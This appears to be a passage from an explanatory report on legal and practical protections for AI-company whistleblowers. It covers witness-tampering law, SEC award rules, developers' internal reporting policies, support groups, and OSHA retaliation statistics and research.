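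An AI researcher on a visa has a better argument for using a pseudonym than one whose dismissal was already in the news. In California's state courts, a judge can usually seal a record only after finding an interest that overrides public access. The state can also refuse to name a confidential informant if secrecy matters more than disclosure in that case, but this does little to protect her once the state needs her to testify.

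She also needs her own lawyer. The company's lawyers represent the company, which can decide to pass her interview answers to prosecutors or use them against her. Once the company's lawyers know she has a lawyer in the matter, professional rules generally require them to go through that lawyer, though her manager can still talk to her directly. If the company offers to pay for a lawyer, she should choose one who does not depend on it for future work.

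A manager accused in a report should not control the reporter's pay, performance review or access to systems while an inquiry is open. Giving those decisions to someone else is usually better than moving the reporter, because a transfer can look like a punishment and take her away from the evidence. No statute specific to AI workers requires employers to do this. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) mentions temporary changes to reporting lines only in its appendix for India, for sexual harassment inquiries. Its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so a hostile manager could present a bad review as ordinary management.

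### When pressure is a crime

18 U.S.C. 1512 makes it a federal crime to threaten or corruptly persuade someone in order to stop her testifying in an official proceeding or telling a federal officer about a federal offence. The maximum sentence is 20 years. Intentional harassment that hinders or dissuades a witness can bring up to three years. The proceeding need not have started, so a threat made before a congressional hearing can count.

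In the federal witness-tampering law, "official proceeding" means a federal one, which leaves out California's suit against OpenAI, though the state has its own offence of dissuading a witness. Prosecutors also have to prove intent. In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court overturned an accounting firm's conviction because the jury instructions did not require proof that the firm knew it was doing wrong. Intent may be hard to prove if a manager tells an engineer to "think about your career" before a hearing, since the remark could be a threat or clumsy advice.

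The Sarbanes-Oxley provision that makes it a crime to retaliate against an informant, 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), applies only if the informant gave the information to a federal law enforcement officer. It can cover someone who tells the FBI about fraud, but not someone who tells only a congressional committee or California's Attorney General, or who reports a danger that breaks no federal criminal law.

### How the SEC pays for continued help

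The SEC gives whistleblowers a financial reason to keep cooperating. Under eCFR's *§ 240.21F-8 Eligibility and forms*, it can require a whistleblower who wants an award to provide further help, including follow-up meetings. The rule requires testimony only about her eligibility for the award, but investigators can subpoena her for sworn evidence about the company.

An award is between 10% and 30% of the money the authorities collect. Within that range, "ongoing, extensive, and timely cooperation" can increase the percentage, according to the National Law Review. Zuckerman Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program Award Factors* describes a presumption in favour of the full 30% where the largest possible award is $5 million or less. The whistleblower can lose that presumption if she gave limited assistance, delayed unreasonably or took part in the wrongdoing.

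If an AI developer paid $10 million for misleading investors about its monitoring, the engineer's award would be between $1 million and $3 million, with a presumption of $3 million. If she had sent one tip and then ignored the staff's calls, she could lose up to $2 million of that. She would receive the money only after the case ended, so it couldn't support her during the investigation.

SB 53 offers whistleblowers no award, and copying the SEC's percentages would not create a large one. A 30% share of SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty for one violation would be $300,000, a little over half the median annual pay that Anthropic's engineers report.

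The main objection to awards is that they damage a witness's credibility. The company's lawyer can ask how many millions she will receive if the company loses, and she has to answer. She may also have exaggerated the violation, or waited for it to grow, to get a larger award.

There is little evidence on how jurors react to witnesses who have received incentives. Neuschatz, Lawson and colleagues (2008) had people read criminal trial transcripts in which a witness said that the defendant had confessed. Telling them that the witness had received an incentive did not affect their verdicts. That suggests payment may harm credibility less than lawyers fear, but also that jurors may not be suspicious enough. The result may not apply to engineers who testify about AI safety, because the witnesses in the study were informants and reading a transcript is much less vivid than watching a cross-examination.

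Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied how larger incentives affect the quality of cases, using appeals court rulings that changed how attractive the False Claims Act was to whistleblowers in different parts of the United States. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits, longer government investigations, and a larger share of suits that the government joined or that ended in settlement. If money had mainly attracted liars, those shares should have fallen. But lawyers who work for a share of the recovery reject many weak claims, so a scheme without them might do worse.

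The credibility problem seems manageable for a report about monitoring. The engineer can disclose the possible award at the start, and paying her would not change the alert log. The objection is stronger when she is the only witness to what an executive said.

### What the developers promise

Internal policies matter because most people raise their concerns inside the company first. *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign for companies to publish these policies, cites SEC data showing that about three-quarters of whistleblower award recipients had done so, though that figure covers only people whose tips succeeded.

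Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight developers. AIWI's *The Publish Your Policies Programme* tracks what companies have released since.

| Developer | Quality score, November 2025 | Published policy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.8 | Yes, revised in January 2026; covers misconduct and any good-faith safety concern |
| Anthropic | 4.7 | Partial, since December 2025; covers suspected breaches of its own safety policy |
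| Google DeepMind | 4.9 (Google) | None listed by AIWI |
| Meta | 2.2 | None listed by AIWI |
| xAI | 1.0 | None listed by AIWI |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | Not tracked by AIWI |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | 0.0 | Not tracked by AIWI |

Google's top score seems inconsistent with Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), which found that DeepMind had no public policy. The score presumably reflects documents for Google as a whole. It also dates from before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI revised its own, so the small gaps between the top three mean little now.

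OpenAI's policy is broader than SB 53 in some respects. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it covers safety concerns even if they don't involve a catastrophic risk. It lets staff report to outside authorities without telling the company and lists the California Attorney General's hotline. Reporters can exchange messages with the company anonymously through the Integrity Line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days.

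The policy treats safety concerns less formally than misconduct. For a safety concern, the compliance team asks whether the right people have made a decision with enough information, which under the policy is not a formal investigation. The company may contact some reporters 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes to ask about retaliation, but that step is in the misconduct procedure, so it might never contact an engineer who had raised only a safety concern.

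The policy lists only government bodies as outside authorities, so it does not promise protection for speaking to METR or a journalist. It also gives the unauthorised use of "alternative communication channels" as an example of misconduct. OpenAI could cite that line against the researchers who used Signal, though it hasn't publicly said which rule it relied on.

Anthropic's policy is narrower. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy covers suspected noncompliance with the company's main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. An employee worried about a danger that the framework doesn't mention would have to use other channels, whose rules outsiders can't check.

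None of these documents shows whether a company keeps its promises. AIWI's *AI Companies* finds that none of the six developers it lists, including France's Mistral, publishes the outcomes of its whistleblowing system. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* recorded no new public retaliation incident at OpenAI since that summer. The disputed dismissals of 2026 followed within a year, while a policy forbidding retaliation was in place.

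### Who helps AI workers

AIWI runs a Contact Hub that connects insiders at AI companies with specialised lawyers, often for free, and offers Defense Grants towards their costs. Its Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. That could have helped an engineer who saw an empty dashboard and wasn't sure what it meant. Psst, which runs the digital safe for matching reports, also provides lawyers.

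Some older organisations work across industries. Whistleblower Aid, a legal nonprofit, represented Frances Haugen. The Signals Network offers whistleblowers legal, psychological and career support, which is useful to someone who has lost her job and her colleagues.

A reporter should ask any of these groups early on who her lawyer will be and whether her conversations with the group are privileged. Conversations with a campaigner or technical expert may not be, and the company could later demand the messages. AIWI also campaigns for new laws, and a case might make good publicity for that work when the reporter would rather keep it private. None of these groups appears to have published how many AI workers it has helped to continue cooperating with an investigation.

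### What happens to people who report

Estimates of how often employers retaliate vary widely. In a 2010 survey by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, about a third of those identified as the source of a report said they had experienced threats or reprisals. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative found that 44% of American workers who reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation in 2017, and 79% in 2020. Such a large increase in three years is probably due in part to how the survey measured retaliation. All these figures depend on what employees perceived, and none concerns AI.

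Official outcomes are easier to count. OSHA publishes the results of retaliation complaints under each law. Adding up fiscal years 2018 to 2023 gives the following totals:

| Outcome | All laws (19,003) | Sarbanes-Oxley (803) | Aviation law (484) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the employee | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Settled | 24.0% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| Dismissed | 56.9% | 58.0% | 68.2% |
| Employee moved the case to court | 1.7% | 11.1% | 0% |
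| Withdrawn | 16.3% | 10.3% | 12.4% |

OSHA rules for the employee in only 1% of complaints, but more than that may be justified. Employers have good reason to settle the strongest cases first. Dismissals include complaints that were filed too late or fell outside the law, and a judge can later reverse OSHA's decision. The figures also do not show why employees withdrew their complaints. Some may have given in to pressure, while others may have found a new job or learned that their claim was weak.

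Whistleblower cases are slow, especially in California's region. An audit by the DOL Office of Inspector General found that most investigations there were badly overdue and that 96% of its sample lacked at least one essential element of a proper investigation. FEDweek reports that the sample was only 75 cases and that the legal time limits were 30, 60 or 90 days. Nationally, investigations took an average of 279 days to close in early 2020, according to Law360's *Key OSHA Virus Whistleblower Insights From Watchdog Audit*.

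OSHA says that the average pending case was 151 days old in fiscal 2025, down from 187 a year earlier. Because that figure covers only open cases, it doesn't show how long an employee should expect to wait for a result. Staff fell from 145 to 114 between 2023 and 2025, and the Labor Department wants to move Sarbanes-Oxley, aviation and most other non-workplace-safety complaints to a new Office of Civil Rights. OSHA has also planned to record all whistleblower interviews, which would preserve an employee's own words if she later withdrew.

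### What seems to help

Financial rewards appear to bring more people forward. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where False Claims Act rewards are often available, and 14% elsewhere. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person was dismissed, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. The study covered only frauds that came to light, so it leaves out everyone who gave up before then.

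Financial support may also help reporters resist pressure to withdraw. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that employees filed more workplace-safety complaints with OSHA after their states raised unemployment benefits. Those benefits would replace only a small part of an AI engineer's salary, but the result supports offering reporters defence grants and early reinstatement.

Legal protection can make investigators less willing to act on reports. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) ran a laboratory experiment in which some participants could report an employer and others decided whether to investigate. Protection based on what the reporter claimed to believe led to more true reports but also more false ones, and the false ones made investigators less willing to act. Protection that depended on the facts reduced this problem. SB 53 and S.1792 both use a belief standard, but they require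 the belief to be reasonable. A strict factual test would be risky in AI safety because an engineer often can't see enough of the system to be certain, and she might stay silent until an accident happened.

These studies mostly measure whether people report. None follows reporters for years to see who is still answering investigators' questions when a case reaches court. The Labor Department could begin to fill that gap by recording why employees withdraw their complaints.
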